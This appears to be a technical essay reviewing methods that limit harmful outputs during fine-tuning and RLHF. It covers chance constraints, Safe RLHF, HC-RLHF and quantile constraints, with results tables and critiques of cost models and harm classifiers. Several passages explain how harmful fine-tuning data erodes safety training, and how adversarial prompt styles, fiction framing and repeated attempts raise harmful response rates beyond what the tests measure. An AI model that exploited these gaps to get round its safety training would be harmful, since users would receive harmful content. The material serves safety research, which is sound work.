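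With these settings, the constraint limits the average of max(0, Δ) to at most 0.005. This is Markov's inequality again, so the method still limits an average, although it was meant to go beyond averages. This limit is better than one on the plain average because gains on some examples cannot offset losses on others. If 95% of examples improved by 0.1 and the other 5% degraded by 1.9, the plain average would be zero, but the ramp would average 0.95.

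A steeper ramp is closer to the count for small degradations but further from it for large ones. With β = 100, the ramp is zero for any degradation below 0.09, but an example at 0.2 contributes 11 instead of 2. With β = 1, an unchanged example contributes 0.9, so even the reference model fails the constraint.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested β = 1 and β = 10, and values of α from 1% to 20%. The share of harmful responses stayed between 30% and 32%. They regard this as robustness, but it also means that changing α had little effect on how often the model gave a harmful response.

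### Correcting the gradient

Write L for the loss on the new task and g for the average of the ramp minus α, so that g ≤ 0 means the constraint holds. Ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction −∇L. The method looks for the closest direction d that satisfies ∇g · d ≤ −κg, where κ sets how quickly training must repair a violated constraint. The solution is

$$d\ =\ -\nabla L-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \lambda=\max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\kappa g-\nabla g\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\Big).$$

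If a model has two parameters, with −∇L = (2, 1), ∇g = (1, 0) and g = 0, then increasing the first parameter would break the constraint. The formula gives λ = 2 and d = (0, 1), which removes that increase and keeps the rest of the step. Unlike an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, λ depends only on the current gradients, so no error accumulates from earlier steps.

The experiments set κ to one divided by the learning rate. To a first approximation, the next step then brings g back to zero or below, however large the violation was. This reasoning requires exact values of g and its gradient, and plain gradient steps. The experiments instead used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter, and estimated g from small batches.

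Each step used ten task examples and a separate batch of ten safety examples. If the true violation rate is 5%, the rate observed in a batch of ten has a standard error of about 6.9 percentage points and can only be a multiple of 10%. The ramp is less coarse, but a single example with a degradation of 0.05, half the threshold, uses up the allowance for the whole batch. In practice, the correction responds mostly to individual examples that get worse rather than to the overall violation rate.

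Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer to g to allow for sampling noise. The buffer would have to stay below 0.05, or the reference model would fail. Running the finished model once over all 5,000 examples would give the exact violation rate on those data, but they do not report that rate.

### Three models and three tasks

The safety examples come from a public data set described in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). To create the reference models, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three open models on these safe answers: Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They then fine-tuned each reference model on 1,000 examples, half from the new task and half harmful questions with harmful answers. The new tasks were judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

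Harm is measured as the percentage of each model's responses to 700 new harmful prompts that an automatic classifier flagged. Task accuracy is the percentage of correct answers to 200 questions. Each cell gives harm, then task accuracy. The fine-tuned results are averages over three runs.

| Model and task | Reference | Plain fine-tuning | SafeLoRA | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, reviews | 35.0; 94.0 | 54.6; 97.3 | 36.3; 95.2 | 34.0; 95.7 |
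| Qwen 4B, news | 35.0; 89.0 | 54.5; 89.0 | 35.8; 89.8 | 34.0; 92.7 |
| Qwen 4B, maths | 35.0; 17.0 | 63.7; 63.3 | 35.8; 13.5 | 36.0; 26.7 |
| Qwen 9B, reviews | 54.6; 98.0 | 67.0; 98.0 | 53.1; 96.7 | 53.9; 95.7 |
| Qwen 9B, news | 54.6; 85.5 | 67.2; 90.3 | 50.9; 88.5 | 53.6; 90.2 |
| Qwen 9B, maths | 54.6; 25.0 | 68.1; 30.0 | 50.1; 25.8 | 54.8; 32.5 |
| Llama 8B, reviews | 78.6; 83.0 | 91.0; 99.5 | 79.4; 87.8 | 77.6; 98.5 |
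| Llama 8B, news | 78.6; 85.0 | 91.5; 98.0 | 79.0; 91.0 | 78.5; 92.8 |
| Llama 8B, maths | 78.6; 17.5 | 89.4; 35.5 | 77.8; 17.3 | 79.4; 26.8 |

The chance constraint kept harm within about a point of the reference model in all nine rows, while plain fine-tuning raised it by 11 to 29 points. SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weights after fine-tuning, had slightly lower harm in five rows but usually lower accuracy. Of the other six defences in the main comparison, only AsFT, which penalises weight changes that stray from the direction of the safety training, stayed close to the reference model in every row. Vaccine and Booster, which try to make a model resistant before fine-tuning, often ended with more flagged responses than plain fine-tuning.

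The loss of accuracy was greatest in mathematics. The two Qwen models answered 28% and 38% of the maths questions correctly before any safety training, and both scored slightly lower after fine-tuning on mathematics under the constraint. A less strict defence can offer a better trade-off between accuracy and safety when fewer of the training examples are harmful. With 5% harmful examples, the smaller Qwen model reached 62% accuracy with 42% of responses flagged under SafeGrad, which removes conflicts between the task and safety gradients. Under the chance constraint, it reached 40% accuracy with 39% flagged. The extra gradient also doubled the time per training step.

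A model that is no worse than the reference model can still be unsafe if the reference is unsafe. The original models had flagged rates of 43%, 43% and 55%. Safety training lowered the rate to 35% for the smaller Qwen model but raised it to 55% for the larger one and 79% for Llama. One likely reason for the increases is that Alpaca-7B, an older and weaker model, wrote the stored answers, and imitating them may have overwritten better refusals.

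Entesari and Fazlyab also started from safer reference models, trained with a defence called Antibody, that had flagged rates of 20%, 22% and 43%. Fine-tuning under the chance constraint raised these rates by 12 to 22 points, although the constraint was supposed to prevent degradation. Antibody's fine-tuning method kept harm lower on reviews and news, while the chance constraint did better on mathematics.

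Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that the probability of the stored answers does not fully capture the extra safety. This seems right, because a stored answer of sixty words has a tiny probability, so a model can leave that probability unchanged while shifting probability from other refusals to harmful answers. A model can also make one refusal less likely and still refuse in different words.

### High-confidence RLHF and the average cost

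Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids that weakness because the language model trains on its own responses. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, added a cost model that gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. They wanted every response to score zero or less, but that was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average score instead and adjusted its weight with a Lagrange multiplier. Harmless responses can therefore offset harmful ones in the average.

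The share of responses that people judged harmful still fell from 53% to 2.45% over three rounds of training with the average-cost constraint, but the designers had no way to choose the final share in advance.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains a model under a pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. It then samples responses to held-out prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average cost,

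$$U\ =\ \bar c\ +\ t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where c̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of m sampled costs, and t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. If U is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

The 10% in this guarantee is the chance of returning a model whose average cost is too high, not the permitted share of harmful responses. Suppose 4,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 10. Then U is −0.1, so the model passes a limit of zero, even though about 49% of its responses cost more than zero if the costs are Gaussian. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF as replacing the average-cost constraint with a high-confidence guarantee. This description is easy to misread because the guarantee is still about the average.

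The use of zero as the boundary between harmless and harmful responses is also doubtful. Dai and colleagues trained their cost model on "safe" and "unsafe" labels as well as comparisons, which tied zero to that boundary. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons alone. Adding 5 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so nothing in their training sets the boundary at zero.

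In 30 trials with a small model, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average cost was above the limit. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials support the pessimistic training but do not show whether the test would reject a model above the limit. In single runs at five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest. GPT-4o-mini compared HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF versions of a Llama model on 100 prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF version less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29.

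The same kind of test could limit the share of harmful responses if it recorded whether each response was harmful, as 0 or 1, instead of its cost. If 180 or fewer of the responses to 4,000 fresh prompts were harmful, we could conclude with 90% confidence that the true share is below 5%.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, comes closer to limiting the share of failures directly. It compares the quantiles of a model's costs with those of a reference model. The aim is to lower every quantile, but the constraint only adds up the improvements and requires a total of at least 10. A model whose costs fall by 12 over the lower 90% of the distribution meets the constraint, even if the highest 10% of its costs rise a lot. The designer can reduce this problem by giving the highest quantiles more weight.

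Safe RLHF produced safe responses 93% of the time according to the cost model, and a version that weights only the worst costs did so 97% of the time. The version closest to a chance constraint, which concentrates on one quantile, reached 88% and varied widely between training runs. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, the version that weights only the worst costs beat Safe RLHF on 29% of prompts, lost on 25%, and tied on the rest.

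### Unfamiliar prompts and unreliable judges

All these limits apply to prompts like those in the sample. HC-RLHF's guarantee explicitly assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. The BeaverTails prompts are provocative questions averaging 14 words, each taken from the start of a conversation. They provide little evidence about what a model does late in a long conversation, or when a user disguises a request as fiction. Ji and colleagues also note that their 14 categories may not cover every kind of harm.

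This assumption is weaker for a language model than for a spacecraft, because users can look for prompts that make the model fail. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 2% of ordinary prompts and 50% of prompts in a new style. If one prompt in ten uses the new style, 6.8% of all responses are harmful, but an attacker who uses only that style gets a harmful response half the time. Repeated attempts also make at least one harmful response more likely, just as a longer run gives a robot more chances to fail.

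The labels are a separate problem, because some of the "safe" answers that the constraint protects may be harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab took their examples from the smaller version of BeaverTails, where one person labelled each answer. In the larger version, crowdworkers agreed on whether an answer was safe only 82% of the time. In a test by Ji and colleagues, the classifier that scored Entesari and Fazlyab's final results agreed with people less well than GPT-4 did. The share of responses it flags also depends on its cut-off. Half of the original Llama model's responses had harm scores above 0.435, so raising the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.44 would have lowered the share flagged from 55% to below 50%.

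Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to keywords. For example, the model rated a response unsafe when it told a novelist that picking a lock requires a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. They trained a replacement on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, which agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time.

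Even that is not accurate enough to check a 5% limit directly. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 8% of harmful responses and 8% of harmless ones. A model with a true harmful share of 2% would have a measured share of 9.7%, and a model that never gave a harmful response would still have a measured share of 8%. More prompts would reduce the sampling error but not this bias. A designer can estimate the classifier's two error rates from a sample of responses that people have checked and correct the measured share, but the result still depends on how well those people agree.
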